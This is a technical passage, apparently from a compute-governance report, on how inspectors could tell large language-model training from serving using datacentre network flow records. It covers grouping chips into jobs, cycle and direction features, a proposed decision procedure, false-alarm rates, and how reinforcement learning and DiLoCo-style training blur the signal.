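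Other serving traffic can link groups that would otherwise be separate. Any prefill server may send caches to any decode server, and many servers may share one pool of stored caches. If the inspector counts every flow as a connection, an entire fleet could appear to be one job. Ignoring small flows and treating one-way transfers separately helps, but cache transfers can be large.

Which chips communicate with each other can also help distinguish training from serving. The main gradient groups in the Nemotron-4 run took only one GPU from each server, whereas an expert-parallel group usually includes every chip in each of its servers. In a ring, a chip sends gradients to one other chip, while a chip in a 320-chip expert group may send data to all 319 others. Neither pattern is guaranteed, because fully sharded training can put every chip of a server in the same group, and some training software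 exchanges compressed gradients by all-to-all.

Serving groups can also change size while they run. vLLM (2026) describes a command that adds or removes workers in a running expert-parallel deployment. Most training runs keep the same layout throughout, although Meta's software can drop a group with a broken machine. A group that grows every morning and shrinks every night is almost certainly serving.

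One measurement suggests that topology may not help distinguish training from serving in small jobs. Gupta and colleagues found that only a handful of the 16 GPUs serving DeepSeek-V3 exchanged much data, and very little of it left the servers. They report the same behaviour in training and fine-tuning. By contrast, in the 2,048-GPU Nemotron-4 run, groups that communicated only through network cards carried 70.4% of the recorded bytes. Scale probably explains much of the difference, but nobody has tested the same model at both sizes.

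Gradient exchange also travels further across the network than most other training traffic. Si and colleagues place data parallelism in the outermost part of the network. An inspector at the outer links therefore sees less traffic overall, but a larger share of it is of a kind that serving replicas do not exchange. This makes location and scaling more useful than volume. A small transfer that links hundreds of servers and stays the same size regardless of user activity is better evidence of training than a much larger transfer inside a rack.

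### Direction and layer order

In pipeline-parallel training, gradients as large as the activations flow back from stage to stage. In serving, the last stage only has to send the chosen tokens back to the first stage so that the next pass can begin. When the 70-billion-weight model generates 64 answers at once, about 2.1 megabytes move forward across each stage boundary per pass. The returned tokens, at four bytes each, total 256 bytes, about 8,000 times less. Xu and colleagues measured forward transfers that match this calculation, but the size of the returned data is an inference.

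Slow sampling does not hide this difference, because hourly totals preserve the ratio between the two directions. But the inspector needs to know where each transfer went. A chip in the middle of a serving pipeline receives activations from one neighbour and sends about as much to the other, so its network card shows balanced traffic even though nothing flows backward. Switch flow records can provide this information if the pipeline crosses a switch.

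Scher and Thiergart propose enforcing the direction as well as observing it. The operator would declare which chips hold the early layers and which hold the later ones, and the network would allow data to pass only from early to late. They expect this to require custom equipment and say it is unclear how easily an operator could get round it. An operator might do so by connecting the stages in a loop. With four stages, stage 4 could send gradients to stage 3 through stages 1 and 2, so all the data would travel in the permitted direction. The link from stage 4 back to stage 1 would then carry gradients instead of a few tokens, so the inspector would have to limit that link too.

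Serving can also produce large transfers in both directions, so they do not prove training. Under expert parallelism, tokens go to the experts and results of similar size come back. The same happens when an operator puts attention and experts on separate servers, a setup for which vLLM (2026) announced a plug-in. The attention servers send activations and routing information, and the expert servers send back their outputs.

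The timing of the return traffic is different in these cases. An expert server returns its results to the chips that sent the data, and the next layer cannot begin until it does. In a four-stage training pipeline, a micro-batch passes from stage 1 through to stage 4, and its gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse order, so stage 1 sends first but receives return traffic last. An observer needs a separate time for each transfer to see this sequence, and overlapping micro-batches make it harder to follow.

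Sharded training also reverses its layer order between the forward and backward passes, while serving always runs from the first layer to the last. *Starscream* (2026) describes the usual training schedule, in which a chip gathers the next layer's weights during the forward pass while it computes the current layer. During the backward pass, it reduce-scatters one layer's gradients while it computes those of the preceding layer.

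The reversal is hard to see in a dense model because nearly all its layers are the same size, and a sequence of 80 equal transfers looks the same in either direction. The exceptions are the embedding and output matrices at the two ends. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each would have about 1.05 billion weights in the example model, compared with somewhat under 0.9 billion for a layer. If the software sent each of these matrices separately, the larger transfers would come in pairs where the order reverses. Software that collects gradients into equal buckets would hide this pattern too.

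Mixture-of-experts training leaves a clearer trace, because each layer has its own uneven routing pattern. Li and colleagues found that the backward pass repeats these patterns from the last layer to the first, which is one of the most specific signs of training. But they measured this in one small model. Padding, or keeping the expert traffic on links that the inspector cannot tap, would hide the pattern.

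### Traffic inside a server

Researchers disagree about how much an inspector could learn from the links inside a server. Heim and colleagues list bandwidth within servers as a useful signal because different patterns correspond to different workloads. They add that disguising it could substantially reduce the operator's efficiency. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth within servers "may not be a useful differentiator".

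The worked example supports Scher and Thiergart on volume. Tensor parallelism in training sends 143 gigabytes per chip in a 2.05-second step, or about 70 gigabytes per second. In serving, decode sends about 10 gigabytes per second. Prefill sends data faster than training, because training performs three times as much arithmetic per token but only twice as many all-reduces. At the same 400 teraflop/s per chip, eight chips would read a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.09 seconds and send 9.2 gigabytes each, or 105 gigabytes per second. A server that alternates between prefill and decode could therefore average 70 gigabytes per second, the same as the training run.

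Heim and colleagues could still be right that finer patterns separate training from serving. The backward pass performs as many all-reduces as the forward pass but takes about twice as long, so all-reduces in training should alternate between a faster pace in the forward pass and a slower one in the backward pass. Serving has no such alternation, though switching between prefill and decode also changes the pace. To detect the alternation, an inspector would need timing of a millisecond or better on the links that are hardest to tap. An inspector with that much access could probably find easier evidence elsewhere.

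### The features side by side

In the table, M marks entries based on measurements, and R marks entries based on calculation, suppliers' descriptions or reasoning about how the software works. Most M entries come from a single experiment or run.

| Feature | Dense serving | Expert-parallel serving | Sharded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume between servers | About 10 kB/s if each replica fits in a server (M), about 4 GB/s per chip if tensor parallelism spans servers (R) | From almost nothing to 25 GB/s per chip (R) | 1 to 3 GB/s between two servers (M), about 6 GB/s per chip in the large example (R) |
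| Average volume inside a server | 10 GB/s per chip in decode, 105 in prefill (R) | Up to all of the expert traffic (R) | About 70 GB/s per chip with tensor parallelism (R) |
| Main collectives | All-reduce (M) | All-to-all, or all-gather and reduce-scatter (R) | All-gather and reduce-scatter (M) |
| Main cycle | 10 to 100 milliseconds (R) | About 50 milliseconds, with possible rebalancing every few minutes (R) | Seconds to tens of seconds (R) |
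| Response to more users | Larger messages (R) | Larger messages unless padded (R) | None (R) |
| What message size depends on | Tokens and hidden size (M, single requests) | Tokens, hidden size and experts per token (R) | Number of weights, for gradients (R) |
| Chips joined by heavy traffic | One replica, often one server (R) | One deployment, up to hundreds of chips (R) | The whole run, 2,048 GPUs for Nemotron-4 (M) |
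| Return traffic | A few bytes per token between pipeline stages (R) | Activation-sized replies within each layer (R) | Activation-sized gradients between pipeline stages, if the run uses them (R) |
| Layer order | First to last (R) | First to last (R) | First to last, then reversed (R), with routing patterns repeated in one small mixture-of-experts model (M) |

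## Turning flow records into a verdict

The comparison above describes features of jobs, but a flow log lists only transfers between addresses. An inspector must therefore first work out which chips belong to the same job and when each step begins. Two cloud companies run software that does this without access to customers' code. Jiang and colleagues built LLMPrism for Huawei Cloud, and *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name at Alibaba Cloud. Both systems recover the layout of a training run from its traffic, but neither determines whether a job is training, because the platform's operator already knows that it is.

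Total traffic per switch is not enough to tell training from serving. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster used to develop language models, where one group of switches carried between 254.5 and 626.9 gigabytes per second to and from its servers within a few seconds of one job's peak. A separate job on six servers inflated those figures because it used the same switches, and the byte counters could not separate the two jobs' traffic. Flow records can separate them because each record lists its sender and receiver.

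### Grouping chips into jobs

LLMPrism starts by putting each GPU in its own group. For each flow record, it then merges the sender's group with the receiver's. At the end, GPUs are in the same group if they exchanged data, directly or through other GPUs.

In the 2,048-chip training example, this would produce eight groups. Tensor-parallel traffic among the eight chips in a server runs over NVLink, which the switches cannot record. The gradient and pipeline traffic links each chip only to chips in the same position in other servers, so each group has one chip from each of the 256 servers. LLMPrism then merges groups that cover exactly the same servers, which turns these eight into one job of 2,048 chips.

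Jiang and colleagues tried this on a training cluster with 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 jobs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result by hand with the teams running those jobs.

Requiring an exact match makes the method fragile. If one chip's flows were missing from the log for that minute, its group would cover 255 servers instead of 256 and would stay separate. An inspector could accept a near match, since two different jobs would rarely share almost all their servers.

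Serving causes a bigger problem, because the key-value caches sent between servers can make a whole fleet look like one job. It would help if the inspector grouped two chips only when large flows can carry data both ways between them, directly or through other chips. (In graph theory, such groups are called strongly connected components.) In a ring, data that leaves any chip can travel round and return to it, while caches go from prefill to decode and do not come back. The inspector would have to leave out storage servers, because they both send and receive caches. Nobody has tried this on real flow records.

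### Finding the steps and labelling the links

Within a training step, the flows between two chips follow each other closely, and a longer gap comes before the next step. LLMPrism looks for these longer gaps with Bayesian online change-point detection. After each new gap between flows, the method updates the probability that the pattern has just changed, and LLMPrism marks a step boundary when that probability passes 0.95.

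It then counts the different flow sizes between each pair of chips in each step and takes the most common count across steps, so that a few damaged steps do not affect the result. It classifies a pair with a count of one as a pipeline link, since every micro-batch produces transfers of the same size, and a pair with a higher count as a data-parallel link, since the software usually splits a large set of gradients into pieces of several sizes.

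Lost packets and incomplete records cause mistakes. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, this rule labelled 96% of the pairs correctly from one minute of records and 99.61% from ten minutes. The errors were data-parallel links labelled as pipeline links. If GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then all three must belong to the same data-parallel group, so LLMPrism relabels any pipeline link within that group as data-parallel. With this correction, every label was right, even from one minute of records.

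How many wrong links the repair can fix depends on how the chips are connected. In a single ring of 64 chips, it can fix only one. If one link is removed, the other 63 links still join the chips in a line, so the chips at the two ends belong to the same group. Removing two links splits the ring into two pieces, and the repair leaves both links wrong. At a 4% error rate, a ring of 64 would have two or three wrong links. The chips in Jiang and colleagues' jobs probably exchanged gradients with more than two partners each, or worked in small groups.

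The opposite error, mistaking a pipeline link for a data-parallel link, would do more damage. In the example, one such mistake would join two rings of 64, and the repair would relabel the other 63 pipeline links between them. Jiang and colleagues report that the rule classified every pipeline link correctly, so this did not happen in their tests.

The five jobs contained thousands of links, but links in the same job share software and settings, so the test is closer to five observations than to thousands. With five successes out of five, the method could still fail on as many as 45% of jobs, at the 95% confidence level.

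LLMPrism also rebuilds a job's timeline by ending each step when its data-parallel flows end. For one job on 1,024 GPUs, the rebuilt times were within 0.3% of those recorded by profiling software on the machines. An inspector needs the length of a step to calculate the bytes per step, and from that the size of the model.

The same rules would give serving traffic misleading labels. A chip in a 320-chip expert-parallel group sends amounts of data that vary with the text, so LLMPrism would probably label its links data-parallel. A service split into pipeline stages would get pipeline labels. LLMPrism has no label for traffic that belongs to neither kind of training link.

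### Recovering the layout from byte counts

SkeletonHunter needs less data, using only the throughput of each network card, averaged over one second. It finds network faults in Alibaba's training cloud, which has more than 40,000 GPUs, by testing the paths between network cards that communicate. It has to work out which cards those are because customers run their software in containers, isolated packages that share a server, and Alibaba does not record the connections made inside them.

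Liu and colleagues show 900 seconds of readings from a typical training container. Throughput rises to as much as 15 gigabits per second in regular bursts and falls to almost nothing between them. The actual peaks are close to the card's full speed. A 200-gigabit card could send 15 gigabits in 0.075 seconds, but averaging over a second would make that burst look like light traffic. One-second readings are still frequent enough for this platform, where a training step typically takes about 30 seconds, but they would barely be frequent enough for the 2.05-second steps in the example.

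SkeletonHunter applies a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the readings into short stretches and measures the strength of each frequency in each stretch. Cards that serve the same part of the model in different replicas have similar results, because their chips do the same work on different text. The software clusters the cards by this similarity under three conditions:

- The groups should be as equal in size as possible.
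- The size of a group must divide the total number of cards evenly.
- No group may contain two cards from the same server.

The size of each group is then the number of replicas, and dividing the total number of cards by it gives the number of cards per replica. The delays between the pipeline stages' bursts show the order of the stages. Liu and colleagues expect the earliest stage to burst first, but in the model by Ye and colleagues described earlier, the last stage exchanged gradients first. An inspector would therefore have to check which kind of burst the readings show.

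In one example, a 512-GPU job used eight-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. Each GPU had 64 candidate destinations on the network, but only nine were active. That number fits the layout, because a GPU in a middle pipeline stage has seven counterparts in the other replicas and two neighbours in the pipeline.

Liu and colleagues report 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall for detecting network failures, but give no accuracy for the recovered layouts. They also warn that the method may go wrong when a customer is debugging a model or a communication library, or uses a new kind of parallelism. As one remedy, they suggest checking whether the inferred layout keeps matching the real bursts. An inspector could use the same check to identify jobs that fit no training layout, instead of forcing one on them.

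### Classifiers tested on several kinds of work

No published test appears to have tried a network-traffic classifier on both large training jobs and large serving jobs, so nobody knows how often one would mistake serving for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server trial, in which loading a model for serving exceeded the training threshold, comes closest to measuring this. *NVBleed* (2025) tested an attack that identifies programs from NVLink activity, but its ten deep-learning models were all being trained. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* covered 93 training and 40 inference workloads, but it used sensors on the chips.

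High accuracy can mean little when the workloads are very different. In the University of Cambridge technical report *Application identification in data centres*, Popeanga (2025) recorded the traffic of three ordinary data-centre programs: a web application, a key-value store and a benchmark called FeedSim. None of them trains or serves a language model. Popeanga calculated 203 features for each connection, such as packet sizes and the time between packets, and selected a subset for three standard classifiers. All three classifiers reached 100% accuracy. The median time between packets alone separated FeedSim from the other two programs, and Popeanga asks whether the task needed machine learning.

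Recognising different loads on the same program was harder. The three classifiers scored 83%, 58% and 52% at telling whether FeedSim was running at 5, 8 or 10 queries per second. A neural network reached 95%, but it read the first 800 bytes of each connection, including contents that encryption could hide. When those bytes included the standard exchange that opens a connection, its accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing.

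Telling training from serving may be closer to this harder task, because both can use the same model, chips and communication library. A classifier could also learn an incidental difference, such as a software version that only the training team uses, and fail when the operator changes it. Popeanga suspects a similar problem in the Cambridge data, where each program used a different protocol. To guard against this, a tester should keep whole jobs, models and clusters out of the data used to fit the classifier. Popeanga appears to have split the data by connection, so connections from the same run may have been used for both fitting and testing.

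A useful test would also include work that is neither language-model training nor serving. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found highly periodic NVLink traffic in a neuroscience job on a shared GPU cluster. Another job there sent bursts about every 10 and 60 seconds. A detector that looked only for a steady cycle of several seconds could flag jobs like these as training.

### A procedure for reaching a decision

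The procedure below takes its early steps from LLMPrism and adds the decision LLMPrism lacks, whether the traffic comes from training or serving. This proposed procedure is untested, and its thresholds come from the worked examples.

1. Record the transfers between servers for at least a day, with a start time for each burst, along with the traffic on the outside links. Get a map of which chips are in which server.
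2. Add up the pieces of each transfer. Group the chips into jobs, following the direction of the data and leaving out storage servers, and then merge groups that cover the same servers.
3. Estimate how much computing each job could do. At 400 teraflop/s per chip, it takes about 1,600 chips to reach 10^25 operations in 180 days. If the rule concerns only runs of that size, smaller jobs can wait.
4. Find each job's cycle from the gaps between flows. If there are no clear gaps, look for a repeating sequence of sizes.
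5. Label the links and find the exchange that joins the supposed replicas. Measure how many bytes each chip sends in one cycle of it.
6. Compare busy hours with quiet ones, to see whether the bytes per cycle and the bytes per hour follow the traffic on the outside links.
7. Call the job training if its cycle lasts at least a second, the exchange between replicas stays the same size to within 2%, and neither the exchange nor the hourly total follows user demand. Call it serving if its internal traffic does follow demand and the outside links carry about as many tokens as that traffic implies. Call everything else unresolved.
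8. For an unresolved job, ask for another kind of evidence, such as the communication library's log, a record of checkpoints on the storage network, or a sample of the contents.

Step 3 removes many possible false alarms with little effort. A 320-chip serving group looks like a training job in several ways, but it would need about two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations. However, an operator might avoid detection at this step by splitting a large run into small groups that rarely communicate. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart rate the number of chips in a job as a poor test between states, although it may work for a cloud provider with many ordinary customers.

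Watching for a whole day also filters out short jobs. About 70% of the training containers on Alibaba's platform last less than 100 minutes, while a run of 10^25 operations on a few thousand chips takes months. But a long run may stop and restart in new containers, so the inspector should track the servers as well as the container addresses. Containers in the same job can take up to ten minutes to start, so grouping them too early would split the job.

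In the example, the 2% tolerance in step 7 is far larger than the change of about 0.03% in each chip's gradient traffic when one of the 64 replicas is lost, and far smaller than the 75% drop in message size when a serving batch shrinks from 128 tokens to 32. A service that pads its messages could pass the size test, but its cycle would normally be far shorter than a second.

Replacing these fixed conditions with a weighted score would require measuring how often each feature appears in training and in serving to set the weights. The features also overlap. A long cycle and a fixed message size both come from the gradient exchange, so counting them as separate evidence would overstate the case.

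The operator's own serving jobs could supply the missing measurements. If an inspector ran the procedure on 300 independent serving windows and saw no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 windows with no false alarms. Windows from the same job would not be independent, because a job whose traffic resembles training in one window may resemble it in the others too.

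### A synthetic trace

Suppose a provider has 300 servers with eight GPUs each. The 70-billion-weight training run from the earlier example occupies 256 of the servers. Another 40 form a 320-chip expert-parallel group that serves DeepSeek-V3, and the last four each serve a small model independently. The inspector has the flow records and the server map but doesn't know what the servers are running.

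Grouping the chips by flows produces nine groups. Eight have 256 chips each and cover the same 256 servers, so they merge into one job of 2,048 chips. The ninth contains all 320 chips of the expert-parallel service. The other 32 chips exchange almost no traffic between servers and stay ungrouped.

Suppose the training software in the large job collects gradients into 500-megabyte buckets. Each chip has 4,375 megabytes of gradients, which fill eight buckets and leave 375 megabytes for a ninth. Under the ring formula, a chip sends its neighbour eight flows of 984 megabytes and one of 738 each step, for a total of 8.6 gigabytes. The link then carries no more gradients until the next step. Because these links carry two flow sizes per step, they get the data-parallel label. With eight micro-batches per step, a chip in a middle pipeline stage also sends eight 16-megabyte flows to the next stage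 and eight to the previous one. These flows are all the same size, so the links that carry them get the pipeline label.

The chips in the 320-chip group exchange data in amounts that vary with the text, so LLMPrism's size rule would classify these links as data-parallel too. To tell the jobs apart, the inspector compares noon traffic with traffic at 3 a.m., when the service has fewer users and each pass is a little faster.

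| Measurement | 2,048-chip job | 320-chip job |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at noon | 2.05 seconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Cycle at 3 a.m. | 2.05 seconds | 40 milliseconds |
| Sent per chip per cycle at noon | 8.6 GB of gradients | 1.28 GB |
| Sent per chip per cycle at 3 a.m. | 8.6 GB of gradients | 0.32 GB |
| Average rate per chip at noon | 4.2 GB/s | 26 GB/s |
| Average rate per chip at 3 a.m. | 4.2 GB/s | 8 GB/s |
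| Outside traffic at noon | Almost none | 1.6 gigabits/s |
| Outside traffic at 3 a.m. | Almost none | 0.5 gigabits/s |
| Verdict | Training | Serving |

The large job meets all three conditions for training. The smaller job sends about six times as much data per chip at noon, but its traffic falls when user demand falls, and the outside links carry about the number of tokens expected for serving. The four independent servers are too small and too loosely connected for a large training run, so step 3 excludes them.

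This trace is easy to classify because the gradients arrive in clear bursts. If the developer used full sharding instead, the traffic would be nearly steady, with no gaps between steps. Since the layers are almost identical, the most obvious repetition would be one 215-megabyte transfer about every 34 milliseconds, which is within the normal range for a decode pass. The inspector might mistake that interval for the full cycle, and the job would then fail the one-second test. The job would still connect 2,048 chips, and its traffic would still not vary with user demand, so under the procedure the case would remain unresolved and the inspector would look for checkpoints.

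### How much a flag is worth

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when training is rare. There are no measured error rates for network traffic, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports rates for a related method that looks for the rhythm of training steps in a building's electricity use. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute windows and raised false alarms in 1% of windows without a dominant training run.

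Suppose a network classifier did equally well, and an inspector examined 1,000 windows from 1,000 different jobs, 10 of which were training. It would flag 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 training jobs and 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 serving jobs, so about half its flags would be wrong. The proportion depends heavily on how common training is:

| Training jobs per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
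| 1 | 0.96 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 96 | 9 | 91% |
| 500 | 480 | 5 | 99% |

A day has 288 five-minute windows. If the inspector raised an alarm for every flagged window, the 990 serving jobs would cause about 2,850 false alarms a day.

Combining windows can reduce the number of false flags. If errors in different windows were independent, requiring a flag in both of two windows would catch 9.2 of the 10 training jobs and flag only about 0.1 of the 990 serving jobs. But some serving jobs may resemble training all the time. Suppose 0.5% of them trigger a flag in every window, and the others trigger one at random often enough to bring the overall rate to 1%. Requiring flags in two windows, or even a hundred, would then leave about five false flags, nearly all from the jobs that always look like training.

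Kimpson and colleagues combine windows more flexibly, so an inspector can keep watching and stop at any time. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that lack a dominant training run. If k of those score at least as high, the window's p-value is p = (k + 1) ÷ 5,001. They convert this to e = 1 ÷ (2√p), multiply the e values of successive windows, and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. For an ordinary serving window, e averages about 1 but is below 1 three-quarters of the time, so the product tends to shrink. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row would raise it from 1 to 3,125 and trigger an alarm.

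The method is designed to keep false alarms below 0.1% per run, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, it raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that they may be correlated in a real data centre. They also warn that batch inference and groups of prefill servers might have a training-like rhythm. A batch job that scored p = 0.01 every time would set off the alarm within 25 minutes.

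They recommend calibrating the test on windows of the data centre's own traffic, which would show whether batch jobs with a training-like rhythm are common there. If a job keeps triggering the alarm, checking the storage network for new checkpoints would probably help more than examining further windows of the same traffic, because a batch job of this kind has no reason to save new model weights.

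## Workloads that blur the line

The procedure in the previous section works best on a run that exchanges full gradients every few seconds across many servers. Much training no longer fits that pattern. Developers now use much of their computing to have a model generate its own training data. Some runs combine their results only every few minutes, and small fine-tuning jobs may never use the outer network. Developers make these choices for speed, cost or reliability, so an inspector will encounter them even where nobody is trying to conceal training.

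### Reinforcement learning is mostly serving

Once a model can predict text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well each attempt scores. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divides each step into four phases:

1. **Generation:** chips running the current model write many answers to a set of tasks.
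2. **Scoring:** a program or another model grades the answers.
3. **Update:** the training chips compute gradients from the graded answers and change the weights.
4. **Weight transfer:** the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips.

Only the update involves gradients. Generation is ordinary serving, and developers usually run it with standard software such as vLLM or SGLang.

Generation also uses most of the chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning at Reflection AI on a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights. Up to 1,920 chips trained the model while up to 8,576 generated answers. For the larger, 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used eight servers for training and 20 for generation, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. *FlashNext-RL* (2026)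 and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe smaller runs that divide their chips in similar proportions.

| Run | Chips training | Chips generating | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 1,920 | 8,576 | 82% |
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion weights | 64 | 160 | 71% |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion weights | 16 | 56 | 78% |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 8 | 24 | 75% |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 8 | 16 | 67% |

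(The *Olmo 3* rows assume eight chips per server.)

The imbalance in computing is larger still, because the training chips are often idle. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation used about 14 times as much computing as training for the smaller model and five times as much for the larger one. The server counts and waiting time give the same ratio of 14 for the smaller model but a ratio of 10 for the larger, so the estimate of five may allow for idle time on the generating servers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the same models, also found that generation took most of the time and energy. A rule based on training compute therefore has to specify whether to count the computing used to generate answers, which would make the total six times as large at a ratio of five to one.

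### The weight transfers

Suppose a developer uses the 2,048 chips from the training example for reinforcement learning on the same 70-billion-weight model. 512 of the chips train the model as 16 replicas of 32 chips, and the other 1,536 generate answers as 192 independent eight-chip servers. Each update uses 4,096 answers, the batch size in *Stale but Stable* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in which generation and training overlap. Answers average 10,000 tokens.

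1. At the earlier serving rate of 64 tokens every 30 milliseconds, the 192 servers generate the 41 million tokens in 100 seconds.
2. Training on those tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 41 million = 1.7 × 10^19 operations, or 84 seconds on 512 chips. The two halves of the job can therefore run side by side, with one update every 100 seconds.
3. Each training chip sends 2 × 15/16 × 4.375, or about 8.2 gigabytes, of gradients per update. That averages 82 megabytes per second.
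4. Each generating server receives 140 gigabytes of new weights per update, or 17.5 gigabytes per chip. That averages 175 megabytes per second.

The gradient rate is about 50 times lower than in the ordinary training example, mainly because each replica processes 2.6 million tokens between exchanges instead of 62,500. In this example, the transfer of updated weights to the generating chips is the clearest sign of training on the network. Those chips receive 26.9 terabytes of weights per update, over six times the 4.2 terabytes of gradients that the training chips send.

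Real transfers are about this size. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement-learning setups whose weights ranged from 31.9 gigabytes, for a model with 16 billion weights, to 2.05 terabytes, for one with about a trillion. In a separate production workload, they found that chips spent up to 27% of the running time stalled on weight transfers. Several systems, including *FlashNext-RL*, *Instella-MoE* and the one in *Motif 3* (2026), send new weights after every update. *Stale but Stable* compared sending them after every update and after every eighth update.

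The size of a transfer is a better guide than its duration. In the trillion-weight test, 32 servers trained the model and 32 generated answers, with each copy for generation spread over four servers. Each generating server therefore needed about 513 gigabytes, which its network cards could ideally receive in 1.3 seconds. The measured time was about 2.7 seconds, or 2.12 times the ideal. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *SparseRL-Sync*, list published times for other software that range from about one second to 740 seconds for models of roughly a terabyte.

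### What still reveals the update

A normal service rarely changes its weights. When it starts extra replicas, only those replicas load the model, and they load the same version as the others. In reinforcement learning, every generating replica repeatedly receives updated weights from the same small group of chips. In the 70-billion-weight example, the generating servers otherwise exchange almost nothing with each other, so a 140-gigabyte burst into each of 192 servers every 100 seconds would be easy to detect.

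If the generating chips use expert parallelism across servers, the burst is much less obvious. In the 320-chip DeepSeek-V3 deployment described earlier, an update at one byte per weight brings each chip a little over 2 gigabytes. In 100 seconds, the same chip sends about 2,500 gigabytes of expert traffic, roughly a thousand times as much. The update would not stand out in byte counts, but flow records could still reveal it because the weights come from addresses outside the group.

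The updates can leave other traces in the generating chips' traffic. In *Motif 3*, the generating workers pause together briefly before each transfer, and independent serving replicas have no reason to pause at the same moment. In the system that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, new weights also clear the key-value caches, so the chips have to process their unfinished conversations again. A wave of prefill traffic should follow each update. But Reflection's serving instances adopt new weights at different times, which would spread these effects out. (Nobody has looked for either effect in network records.)

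Three engineering choices weaken the evidence from weight transfers.

**Sending only the changes.** Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that about 99.4% of a model's 16-bit weights stay the same from one update to the next. Almost all the weights change in the 32-bit copy that the training chips keep, but most of the changes are too small to survive rounding to 16 bits. In the 70-billion-weight model, the other 0.6% is 420 million weights. Sending only those, with two bytes for each new value and four for its position, would take 2.5 gigabytes instead of 140. The researchers measured reductions of 32 to 54 times, or about 60 to 101 times with compression. With compression, the transfer would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.3 gigabytes, about the size of the key-value cache for a prompt of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. The size also drifts, because the share of weights that changed fell by about a quarter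 over the first eight steps of one test. Such a transfer would fail the 2% size test in the previous section. The gradient exchange among the training chips stays at its full size.

Jiang, Hsia and colleagues have the training chips send only one copy of the model in total to the generating servers. Each server receives some slices and swaps them with the others until all have what they need. This is faster, but it turns a one-way transfer into something like an all-gather among otherwise independent servers. In *Laminar* (2025), the weights instead travel through relay programs in the generating machines' main memory. An observer at the network card would still see them arrive, though perhaps well before the chips start using them.

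**Using the same chips for both jobs.** Some developers alternate all their chips between generation and training, which keeps the weight transfer inside each server. If all 2,048 chips in the example worked this way, they would generate for about 75 seconds and then train for about 21, so a short observation would probably catch only generation. Replicas would still exchange gradients, at 8.6 gigabytes per chip every 96 seconds. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system, does not allow this sharing when generation and training are meant to run at the same time, so the fastest designs tend to keep the revealing weight transfer on the network.

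In small runs, the only traffic between servers may be the weights going out and the answers coming back. *FlashNext-RL* and *Instella-MoE* each trained on eight chips, which would normally share one server, so their gradients would not have needed to leave it.

The earlier procedure would not recognize the 70-billion-weight example as one job. It groups chips only when large flows can run both ways between them, and the returning answers total only 0.4 gigabytes (41 million tokens at 10 bytes each). The procedure would therefore find a training job of 512 chips and 192 unconnected servers. At 400 teraflop/s per chip, the 512 chips would take over a year and a half to reach 10^25 operations, so the screen for large jobs would exclude them. If a group of chips repeatedly sends weight-sized transfers to many others, an inspector should count the senders and recipients as one job.

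### Training groups that rarely communicate

Low-communication training reduces the gradient exchange itself. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. It divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each group takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps, called inner steps, without communicating with the others. In the outer step that follows, each group subtracts its current weights from those it started with, and the groups average the differences. A second optimizer uses the average as a gradient to update the shared weights, and every group starts again from the result.

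For example, suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses the direction of earlier outer steps, which gave a much better model in the original tests.

In the 70-billion-weight training example, combining every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the average traffic between replicas from 4.2 gigabytes per second per chip to about 8 megabytes per second. Each exchange is still 8.6 gigabytes per chip, but it happens once every 17 minutes. An inspector who looks at averages would see almost nothing. Flow records over a day would still show about 84 equal bursts joining all 2,048 chips, which would meet every condition for training in the earlier procedure.

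Detection therefore depends on how long the observation lasts. One minute of records was enough for LLMPrism on ordinary training, but it has only about a 6% chance of including a burst here. An optical tap that moves between links would need about nine days to see three bursts on each of 256 fibres in turn.

The newer versions spread the exchange over time. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and combines them at different times, which lowers peak traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, lets the groups run at different speeds. Each group sends fragments to a separate set of ordinary processors, which combine whatever has arrived and return the result. In Google's tests, the model had 24 fragments, each combined every 24 steps, so each group sent and received one fragment per step.

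With those settings, the exchange again follows the training step. If the 70-billion-weight example had eight groups of 256 chips, each group would send a 5.8-gigabyte fragment about every two seconds. That is only 11 megabytes per second per chip, but the exchange is steady and nearly fixed in size. It would run between the groups and the ordinary processors, so an inspector who recorded only traffic between AI chips would miss it.

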